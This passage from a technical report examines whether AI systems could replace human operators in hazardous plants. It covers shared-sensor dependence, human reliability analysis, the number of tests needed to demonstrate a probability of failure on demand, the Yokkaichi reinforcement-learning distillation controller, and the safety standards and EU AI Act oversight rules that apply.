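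An AI system that runs the process can cause dangerous faults of its own, which none of Equinor's three roles covers. Suppose the AI controller and the trip both rely on one level sensor, which sticks at a low reading once in 1,000 years. The controller keeps filling the tank, and the trip never receives the high reading that would activate it. The tank overflows once in 1,000 years, about nine times as often as all the accidents in the table's third row. The AI function's PFD makes no difference, because one failure has created the danger and disabled both defences. In the crash near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter likewise led the automatic throttle to cut the thrust. For this reason, a layer of protection analysis does not count a control system as protection against faults that the same system causes.

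### Models that include the dependence

A plain product of probabilities has no place for a shared sensor. Wen proposes a Bayesian network instead, which is a diagram of causes and effects that gives each event a probability for every state of its causes. The example needs only three events:

- The sensor fails with a probability of 0.001. If it does, the AI function and the trip both fail.
- If the sensor works, the AI function fails with a probability of 0.009.
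- If the sensor works, the trip fails with a probability of 0.01, whether or not the AI function has failed.

The probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.01, or about 0.00109. Multiplied by 0.1 faults a year, this gives the table's 0.000109. The network gives the same answer as the beta factor, but it also shows the cause, so an analyst can add a second sensor to the diagram and see what changes. Wen also describes a variant, the credal network, that uses a range in place of each probability. This would suit an AI function whose PFD nobody knows well. Both versions still need judgement, since experts usually supply the conditional probabilities.

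HRA researchers are developing similar tools for dependence between human actions. According to the UCLA Risk Institute's *The Risk Institute at the Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management Conference* (2026), Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh separate three sources of dependence: one action following another, conditions that affect both actions, and conditions that change during the accident. They tested the method on a valve operation at a nuclear plant. The second source seems closest to the shared sensor, though their model is about people.

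Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to a person and an AI system that check for hazards in a laboratory together. If the person misses 20 per cent of the hazards and the AI misses 30 per cent, only 6 per cent get past both. Radpour concludes that an AI too unreliable to work alone can still make the laboratory much safer. The 6 per cent figure is 0.2 × 0.3, which is correct only if the two miss hazards independently, although Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case.

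THERP's dependence formulas show how much the assumption matters. With moderate dependence, the person's chance of missing a hazard that the AI has missed rises from 0.2 to 0.31, and both miss 9.4 per cent of all hazards. With high dependence, both miss 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that the person would miss alone. A person who has come to rely on the AI would be close to high dependence.

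Radpour argues for adding an AI to a human checker, but the same reasoning counts against removing the checker. If the laboratory dismissed the checker because the AI was doing well, the share of missed hazards would rise from 6 to 30 per cent. Even if the AI and the checker together missed 18 per cent, they would still miss fewer hazards than the AI alone. A company that removes an operator therefore needs another barrier that fails for different reasons than the AI does.

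### Recoveries that no HEP contains

The comparison so far assumes the operator performs only one defined action and fails at it 4.2 per cent of the time. Operators also take useful actions that no analyst has defined, such as finding the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island. When a company replaces the operator, the risk model includes the loss of the defined action but not the loss of the undefined ones.

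Suppose that operators improvised a way out of half the sequences that the model counts as accidents. The true accident frequency with the operator would then be 0.000021 per year, and the AI with the shared sensor would make accidents about five times as frequent, not 2.6 times. Risk models also leave out many errors of commission, such as shutting off a working pump, which can make the operator look safer than they are. Removing the operator would remove those errors too. An analyst can't tell from the HEP alone which of the two omissions is larger.

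Aviation has the best-known attempt to count what people contribute to safety. Some plans would reduce the role of pilots on the ground that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) objected to such plans in a NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. They cited a finding by a working group of regulators and industry that crews must deal with a malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. Crews handle most of these malfunctions so smoothly that they never appear in the accident statistics.

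*Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024), a set of slides for a 2024 safety forum, builds on this figure to estimate that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, gives the inputs, which are malfunctions on 20 per cent of flights and one accident in about 629,000 flights. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, there is one such accident in about 786,000 flights, and malfunctions occur on a fifth of those flights, or about 157,000.

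Suppose automation replaced the pilots and eliminated every accident caused by pilot error. It would also have to deal with the 157,000 malfunctions, and if more than one of them led to an accident, flying would become more dangerous.

But the figure counts 157,000 malfunctions that required some action by the crew for each accident that pilots helped to cause, not 157,000 accidents prevented. Many of these malfunctions would probably have ended harmlessly, or with a delay, if the crew had done little, and some may be easy to automate. If only one in a hundred would have led to an accident without a competent response, the automation could mishandle one in 1,570 of the dangerous ones and still cause no more accidents than pilots do. Nobody has measured the actual fraction. ALPA also has an interest in the conclusion.

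For the NASA report, Holbrook and colleagues asked 21 airline pilots, between flights at a US airport, to describe an unexpected event in routine operations and how they had handled it. The pilots described, for example, adjusting the pace of their work because the aircraft ahead was slow. The interviewers did not ask how often such events happened, so the interviews do not provide the frequencies that a risk calculation needs. The study covered individual pilots and tower controllers, but not crews as teams, maintenance staff or dispatchers.

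The report's flight data show that crews often depart from the written procedure, but not how often doing so is an improvement. Of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published vertical and lateral arrival paths. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms. An analyst, or an engineer designing a replacement for pilots, would have a poor idea of what pilots do if they worked only from the published procedure.

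A 2023 review for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, examined 20 incident records and five accident reports in which crews faced failing systems. The accidents include successful recoveries, such as the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009. They also include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the crews could not overcome an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Human recovery is therefore a real barrier with an unknown PFD. An analyst can't enter a value for it in the risk calculation, but can list the recoveries that operators at the plant have made and ask the designers what would perform each one without an operator.

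### Applying human reliability analysis to the AI itself

If an AI system does the operator's job, an analyst might try to assess it as an operator, using error types and performance shaping factors. This is more natural for a language model than for a conventional controller, because a language model can read the same written procedures as a crew and can skip a step or carry out a wrong one. In HRA, these are errors of omission and commission.

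*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* (2026) tested language models on shutting down and restarting a simulated reactor. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 control actions, some with irreversible consequences. A single model averaged 66.12 per cent completion over 100 trials, and a hierarchy of models acting as leader, planner and executor averaged 78.46 per cent over another 100.

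The researchers then examined the trial records and defined three types of error: context overwriting, verification omission and rejection deadlock. Verification omission fits Swain's category of omissions. Rejection deadlock, judging by its name, is a standstill in which one part of the system keeps refusing what another proposes, and an analyst looking only for typical human errors might not think of it. The hierarchy reduced some types of error but introduced others that the single model had never made. Designers need to know this to choose between the two systems, and a PFD would not show it.

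The completion figures must be averages of how much of the procedure the models completed, because 100 trials can't produce a success rate of 66.12 per cent. They are therefore not PFDs. A risk assessment needs the share of trials in which the reactor reached a safe state. The models would also need to be far more reliable. To match the crew's failure probability of 0.042 across all 66 actions, a model could fail at only about one action in 1,500, if its failures were independent.

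The case for applying HRA also rests on its performance shaping factors. Conditions affect an AI system's performance as they affect a person's, though not always the same conditions. SPAR-H's eight factors might translate as follows:

| SPAR-H factor | Possible counterpart for a language-model operator |
| --- | --- |
| Available time | Computing time compared with the speed of the accident |
| Stress | None |
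| Complexity | Number of simultaneous faults, or length of the plant record to process |
| Experience and training | How well the training data cover the situation |
| Procedures | The same: procedures may be unclear or out of date |
| Human-machine interface | Quality and format of the plant data |
| Fitness for duty | No clear counterpart |
| Work processes | How the company controls versions and updates |

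Six of SPAR-H's eight performance shaping factors have some counterpart in an AI system, and an analyst could use them as a checklist for designing tests. The multipliers are harder to reuse because they reflect what the method's developers believed about people. For example, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis error probability by 5 for a highly complex task. A language model might handle forty simultaneous alarms as easily as four and then fail because a sensor reports in an unfamiliar unit. Skogstad and colleagues warned that AI could produce unexpected new types of error even when it only assists a person. A method built around human errors could leave these out.

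Base probabilities for an AI would also go out of date much faster than those for human operators. Analysts still use THERP's figures from 1983 because people in control rooms make much the same slips as they did then. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) reports that general-purpose models that process text and images scored 50 to 53 per cent on basic quantitative physics tasks. A handbook based on those scores would have been doubtful a year later, when much stronger models were available.

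An HEP and a PFD also describe different things. Different crews respond differently to the same emergency, and an HEP of 0.042 describes that variation. Many machine-learning systems always give the same output for the same input. Such a system either always handles a particular emergency or always fails at it, and its PFD describes how often the plant will produce an emergency it can't handle. If ten plants use copies of the same model, all ten have the same weakness, whereas ten human crews would share only some weaknesses through common training.

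HRA also needs a definition of the correct action before anything can be counted as an error. A reactor procedure provides that definition, but where there is no procedure, it may be missing. According to a document on the website of ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, hazard analysis of AI applications is very difficult because they generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and their decision-making is opaque.

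Other recent work connects HRA and language models but still studies the reliability of people, not of the model as an operator. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses several language models to imitate a human crew so that analysts can study how teams fail. The simulated behaviour passed plausibility checks at rates of only 43.5 and 52.6 per cent. *NuHF Claw* (2026) uses calculated HEPs to restrict what a language model may decide when it supports a nuclear control-room crew.

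HRA's methods for identifying errors therefore transfer to AI much better than its HEPs do. For human operators in nuclear plants, Shin and Kim (2026) propose that analysts spend less effort on HEPs as automation increases and identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would be dangerous in a given state of the plant. A list of these actions works equally well for a person and an AI system, because opening the wrong valve has the same effect either way. It can also cover the improvised recoveries by recording commands that were needed but never given. The list does not provide a probability, however, so the PFD that the risk calculation needs for the AI function has to come from evidence about that particular system.

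## Technical obstacles: showing that an AI controller is reliable enough

The most direct evidence for an AI function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is a long series of tests. Engineers present the system with emergencies, count the failures and calculate what PFD the results support. They can skip this for a pump because companies have failure records for thousands of similar pumps, but a newly trained AI controller has no such records.

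### The number of tests

If an AI function has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of *p*, it handles *n* independent demands in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a PFD of 0.01, it would have a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so 100 successes are weak evidence that a function's PFD is below 0.01.

Stronger evidence takes enough tests that a system with a PFD of *p* would probably fail at least one of them. If *C* is the required confidence, the chance of passing them all must be no more than 1 − *C*:

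(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95 per cent confidence, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a failure | Plant-years at one real demand in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.042 (the crew's figure in the feedwater example) | 70 | 700 |
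| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 299,560 |

Showing that the AI function is as reliable as the crew would take seven years of operation at a hundred identical plants. Waiting for enough real emergencies to show any lower probability of failure on demand (PFD) would take too long, so that evidence has to come from simulation.

The table assumes that the system never fails during testing. If it fails once, the engineers can continue testing, but they need about 4,740 demands instead of 2,995 for a PFD of 0.001. If they correct the fault, they have a new system and must start counting from zero.

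The 95 per cent figure means that a system no better than the target would pass such a series at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system's PFD is below the target, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the tests.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation makes it practical to run this many tests. If each simulated emergency lasts forty minutes and runs in real time, 29,956 of them take one computer about 2.3 years and a hundred computers about eight days. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is generally pessimistic but acknowledges that testers can demonstrate very high reliability if a system rarely has to respond and each test runs quickly. An emergency function fits that description better than a flight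 computer, which processes ten or more inputs a second.

It is harder to ensure that the simulated demands meet the formula's conditions. The demands must be independent of one another. If a model always responds to an emergency in the same way, repeating that emergency adds no information. Three thousand runs that vary only the size of one leak provide much less evidence of reliability than three thousand different emergencies.

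The demands must also be representative: each kind of emergency must appear in the tests about as often as it would at the plant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and then predict its reliability in another. The plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) supplies the frequencies of these emergencies, except for sequences that the analysts missed.

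Those gaps can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose that one real emergency in 500 has a feature that the simulator leaves out, such as debris blocking a water intake, and that the AI fails in half of these. Its PFD is then at least 0.001. The engineers could still complete 29,956 simulated runs without a failure and conclude that the PFD was below 0.0001, which is at least ten times too low. More failure-free runs on the same simulator would make them more confident in this wrong figure.

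The system must also stay the same. One that learns in service keeps changing, and a company that updates its model starts a new test record with each version. Suppose ten plants share a model that the company updates once a year. If each plant has one emergency every ten years, each version will face on average one real emergency before it is replaced. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on the harm it might do. Engineers can see which lines changed in ordinary software, but retraining a neural network may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Freezing the model avoids this, but the tests still become less representative as conditions at the plant change.

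Finally, testers have to decide whether each response was correct. They can't study 30,000 simulated emergencies one by one, so they use a program called a test oracle. They can make up for an oracle that overlooks half of all failures at random by running twice as many tests, but no number of tests will reveal a type of failure that the oracle always overlooks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that fast computers had made very long test series feasible, but thought that the remaining doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle.

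### The limits that engineers described in 1993

Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with systems that act continuously, such as flight controls. The reliability of these systems is measured by failure rate per hour, not PFD. Aircraft designers aim for a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A single system meeting this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

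Finding and removing faults doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure data from an experiment with six programs, assuming that each program's reliability would keep improving at the same pace. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. The 23rd would take about 340,000 years to show up, because the last faults almost never cause a failure.

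Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

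Their main argument concerns how much an observer can infer from a failure-free record when they know nothing else about the system. They calculate that a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀) of running for a further time *t* without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the system would already need to have run for a billion hours without failing.

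Using several versions of the software helps less than it seems to. Showing that a model has a PFD of 0.01 takes 299 tests. If two separately trained models each met that figure and failed independently, both would fail together only once in 10,000 demands. Both papers reject the assumption of independence for ordinary software. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two models trained on similar plant data would probably be prone to fail in the same rare emergencies, though the 1993 papers don't cover learned systems.

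The lowest PFD that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Readers often take this work to mean that nobody can demonstrate a PFD below about 0.0001, but Littlewood and Strigini denied in 2011 that they had set any such limit. They were more worried that requirements kept getting stricter without matching progress in testing. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England had needed a PFD of one in ten million, and the protection system of a proposed newer British reactor needed one in a billion.

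Testing can therefore show that an AI emergency function meets a target of 0.01 or 0.001, if the simulator is good. Reliability is harder to show for an AI controller that runs a process around the clock. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would take about 3,400 years of failure-free operation, and even a simulator that ran a hundred times faster than the plant would need 34 years.

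### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have checked its design, proved some of its properties mathematically or built similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution, with a weight for every possible probability of failure on demand (PFD), which few engineers could honestly supply.

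Researchers at City University London, including Littlewood and Strigini, later developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It asks the assessor for only a partial belief and then uses the least favourable distribution that is consistent with it. Suppose the target is a PFD of 0.001 and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the function has no dangerous faults at all. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability belongs to a PFD just above 0.001, since a system that barely misses the target is the hardest to expose by testing. After *n* successes, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target is

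0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 747 tests, a quarter of the 2,995 required by the formula without prior evidence.

| Confidence before testing that the function has no dangerous faults | Tests needed for 95 per cent confidence in a PFD of 0.001 |
| --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 2,943 |
| 80 per cent | 1,558 |
| 90 per cent | 747 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

If the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure only that the PFD is no more than 0.0001, the number of tests needed rises from 747 to 830, so the method works even if the assessor doesn't believe the system is perfect. The assessor's starting confidence must still be high, because being half sure barely reduces the number of tests, while being 95 per cent sure makes them unnecessary.

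One possible source of the 90 per cent is a company's record with the same development method. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a probability of 9/10 that the next product will succeed if all eight earlier ones did. But the company would first have to know that all eight had met the target, which could take 2,995 tests for each. The new product would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

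Mathematical proof is a better source of evidence for simple equipment. An engineer may be able to prove that a shutdown circuit always closes a valve when a reading passes a limit. Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, for example that no input within a given range produces a particular dangerous command. These proofs are valuable, but nobody knows how to state "handles every emergency correctly" mathematically for a whole plant. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful for systems that are simple enough to verify, which learned controllers usually aren't.

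### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars have given AI systems far more operating experience than any plant has. In 2016, when American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. The calculation uses the earlier test formula, with miles instead of demands. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

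Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had published results for 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. An earlier peer-reviewed study by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, estimated the reduction at 85 per cent.

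These impressive results came much sooner than the RAND figures might suggest because Waymo could count injuries, which are far more common than deaths. But 127 million miles is too little driving to show much about deaths, since a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, killing one person. The Waymo car did nothing wrong, but the death rate for human drivers also includes such cases. Counting this death raises the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles.

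The record also combines miles driven by different versions of Waymo's software, sometimes with advice from remote staff when a car was stuck, so it doesn't measure how reliable any one version is on its own. A good average can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Every car in the fleet had the same fault, even though the crash statistics remained excellent.

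A chemical company could use Waymo's approach and get results within months by counting minor events, such as how often a controller lets the pressure drift outside its normal range. But the company would need evidence that a controller with few small deviations also has few catastrophic ones. A sensor fault that hides a rising tank level, for example, may not cause any small deviations before the tank overflows.

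### A simple system that can overrule the AI

Engineers have much less to prove about an AI controller if they don't rely on it for safety. They can let it control the process within set limits and add a separate protection system that takes over when a limit is reached, for instance by closing the fuel valve at a fixed temperature. They can verify this rule and the equipment that carries it out by ordinary methods. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* states the underlying principle for life-critical systems, such as those in civil aircraft: a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

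A protection system greatly reduces the evidence required. Suppose a company must show that an AI controller will cause an explosion no more than once in 1,000 years. Without a protection system, the company would need about 3,000 plant-years of operation without a dangerous mistake. If a protection system fails only once in 1,000 demands (a PFD of 0.001), the AI may push the process to the limit once a year, and three plant-years without such an event are enough to show that it stays within that rate. The company must also show that the protection system has a PFD of 0.001, but it can use failure data for standard components to do so. The calculation also assumes that no shared fault, such as the failure of a sensor used by both systems, disables the controller and its protection together.

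The protection system's limit must allow for the AI's worst possible command, because the designers have no proof that the AI will behave as it usually does. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 200 °C, the AI's worst command can raise the temperature by 2 °C a minute, and emergency cooling needs five minutes to stop the rise. The temperature could rise by 10 °C in that time, so the protection system must act by 190 °C, or at a reading of 187 °C if the sensor may read 3 °C too low. This margin costs money if the process is most efficient above 187 °C, and every unnecessary shutdown requires a restart, which has its own risks.

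The AI can also increase the risk of an explosion by triggering the protection system too often. If the controller reaches the limit ten times a year instead of once, explosions become ten times as frequent, even though the protection system is as reliable as it was designed to be.

Simple limits cannot prevent some dangers. A controller might heat and cool a vessel so often that the metal cracks after several years, even though every temperature stays within its permitted range. A protection system may also have no safe state to switch to, because stopping a ship in heavy traffic or an aircraft in flight may be no safer than continuing.

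The most serious gap is in the emergency decisions that human reliability analysts usually assess. In the feedwater example, the crew has to act because the automatic backup has failed. If a simple rule could reliably choose and start another source of cooling, designers could install it and would need neither the crew nor an AI. So although an override makes it much easier to let an AI run the process in normal operation, it does little to prove that the AI can handle an emergency that simple rules can't. A plant with passive cooling may not need that proof.

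### Two valves at a chemical plant

Wen wrote in 2023 that controllers based on machine learning were still on trial in the process industries because these industries require high reliability. In March of that year, the Japanese synthetic-rubber manufacturer ENEOS Materials formally adopted a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. According to Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the controller, no plant had formally adopted reinforcement learning for direct control before.

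In the first test, AI controlled one distillation column in Yokkaichi, which purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make rubber, although Yokogawa's headline said that it had controlled "a chemical plant". Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by an ENEOS manager that Yokogawa sponsored. They had to keep the liquid at the right level, use as much waste heat as possible and maintain the product's quality. Conventional automatic control had not managed all three, particularly when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature.

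The two companies gave the AI control in stages:

1. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI on it, so that its early mistakes did no harm.
2. Engineers compared its decisions with past operating data, including data from times when something had gone wrong.
3. For six months, the AI made recommendations from live data, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The AI then set the valves itself.

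Yokogawa (2022) reported that this last stage began with 35 consecutive days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. No operator had to take over, and all the column's product met its specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C. Steam use fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The companies kept the same AI model even after they modified the plant during the shutdown. Control Global reported that by 2026 the model had been in use for more than four years without causing problems.

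The plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and fixed rules limited what the AI could do. Operators monitored the column and could switch the AI off, so in this report's terms they were on the loop as supervisors. The ENEOS manager said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

The record is good, but it would not be enough without that protection. At 95 per cent confidence, 840 hours without a failure show only that failures are at least 280 hours apart on average, or about twelve days. Four years of continuous running without a failure would raise that minimum to about sixteen months. This would be plenty for a controller behind a protection system with a PFD of 0.001, since it implies an accident less than once in 1,300 years. Without a protection system, the same evidence could not rule out an accident every sixteen months on average, which would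 be alarming. The conditions of the formula hold unusually well here, because the model stayed the same and the evidence came from the real column. But the account comes from the two companies that benefit from it, and no outsider has published a review of the data.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a more hazardous process, acid gas removal, which strips carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system in detail at the time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reported that the plant's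 safety and interlock functions remained fully intact.

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release of 17 November, announced that the new version of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, would include AI functions as standard from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI without human review, says that the new version uses the same learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi column. If so, many more plants could soon use it, and their combined operating hours would give much better evidence if they reported failures to a common database.

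Other suppliers are more cautious. In July, Emerson (2026) introduced AI agents for power and water plants that analyse alarms and recommend actions but leave every command to the operator.

### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Showing that a system meets the minimum requirement for SIL 1 takes 29 tests without a failure, and for SIL 4 it takes 29,956.

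Companies rarely demonstrate software reliability this way. The standard treats software faults as design mistakes and prescribes development and checking techniques that become stricter at each higher SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability.

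Those practices fit a learned model badly, because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no method for checking a neural network's parameters. Its tables of software techniques refer directly to AI only once, where they mark AI programs that correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A company can still use such a program, but it has to justify the choice to an assessor.

The standard sets much looser requirements for a controller that performs no safety function. A company may use one without following the software requirements if it claims no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Proving even this rate by operation alone would take 34 years without a failure, so the four years at Yokkaichi are far too few. However, risk analysts can assume a higher failure rate and make up the difference with better protection.

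ISO and IEC published guidance on AI in January 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a company could be certified as meeting. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that existing standards don't fully fit, but engineers can identify the properties that matter and find other methods of achieving them. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known.

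The report also distinguishes AI by its use, from the most demanding case, where the AI makes decisions within a safety function, to the least, where designers have separated it so thoroughly that it can't affect one. The Yokkaichi controller would probably fall in between, since it performs no safety function but can affect how often the protection system has to act. An AI that replaced the feedwater crew would be at the most demanding extreme, and a deep neural network in that role would be in Class II at best.

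A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025. As a technical specification, it would rank below a full international standard. Until such a document is published, for each project companies and assessors have to negotiate what counts as sufficient evidence for an AI safety function, and a conventional protection system remains the easier choice.

General-purpose AI agents are further from these targets than specialised controllers. Even if the better of the two language-model systems in the simulated reactor experiment had finished the whole procedure in 80 per cent of attempts, it would have had a PFD of 0.2 and missed SIL 1. Newer models may do much better, but the usual tests have too few trials to show it. A perfect result in 100 trials would demonstrate a PFD of about 0.03, barely better than the crew's 0.042, and only for that version of the model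 on that procedure. An agent that can attempt almost any task also faces a far wider range of demands than a controller with two valves, so it is harder to choose a representative set of tests.

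## Regulatory obstacles: rules that require a person

A company that could prove its AI controller reliable would still need legal permission to run a plant without an operator. Three types of rule can prevent it from doing so. Presence rules require a person to be in a particular place, such as a ship's bridge. Oversight rules let the system decide but require that someone can watch and stop it. Proof rules require the company to show that its plant is safe. They may not mention operators, but the evidence they require may not exist yet for an AI system.

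| Rule | Type | What would have to change before an AI system could decide alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US staffing rule for large reactors | Presence | The regulator grants an exemption or licenses the plant under Part 53 |
| International rule that keeps a watch officer on the bridge | Presence | Governments amend the convention |
| European rule of two pilots in an airliner | Presence | The European Union amends the rule |
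| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Oversight | Nothing, if somebody can watch and stop the system |
| Master's role in the planned code for autonomous ships | Oversight | Nothing, if a master ashore can intervene |
| Norwegian rule on manual emergency shutdown | Oversight | Nothing, if people can still trigger the shutdown |
| EU Machinery Regulation on self-evolving safety functions | Mainly proof | An independent assessor accepts the evidence |
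| British major-hazard rules | Proof | The company shows that it has taken all necessary measures |

A government can repeal a rule requiring an operator's presence without any new technology, but it can't supply missing test results by changing the law. In practice the two obstacles are often connected, because a regulator may keep such a rule for lack of proof that the operator is unnecessary.

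### What Article 14 requires

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

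None of this requires a person to make or approve each decision. Article 14 has one such rule, in its last paragraph. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer generally may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The legislators would have had little reason to add this rule if the rest of the article already required human approval.

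Article 14 therefore allows a high-risk system to make every decision, provided that somebody is assigned to oversee it and has the means to intervene. That person is on the loop, as a supervisor. The article forbids out-of-the-loop operation only in the strictest sense, where the company has assigned nobody to oversee the system.

The word "effectively" is harder to apply to fast systems. Suppose an AI system shuts down a compressor within two seconds of detecting a dangerous vibration, too quickly for a supervisor to review the decision. On a strict reading, the system would be illegal because nobody can oversee it effectively. But the article also requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and overseers need their powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". On this lenient reading, the overseer decides in advance whether to use the system and afterwards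 whether to keep using it. The lenient reading is more plausible, since the strict one would ban AI protection where a human response is too slow to help, but it leaves "effectively" with rather little meaning for fast systems.

The stop button is a problem for some systems because they have no safe state to halt in. For example, stopping an AI controller while it is starting a reactor's emergency cooling would be dangerous. A designer could let the overseer switch to another source of cooling instead, but the overseer would then have to diagnose the emergency, and the risk assessment would again have to include the human action that the company wanted to remove.

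No court has settled these questions, and the duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidance on what the requirements mean. It notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

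### When AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under product law or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. The product route covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. These products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which chemical plants use widely.

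The list of uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in chemical production or oil. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, adds that the company using the system must be a "critical entity", which its government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. If two gas companies install the same AI system and only one is a critical entity, the system is high-risk only at that company.

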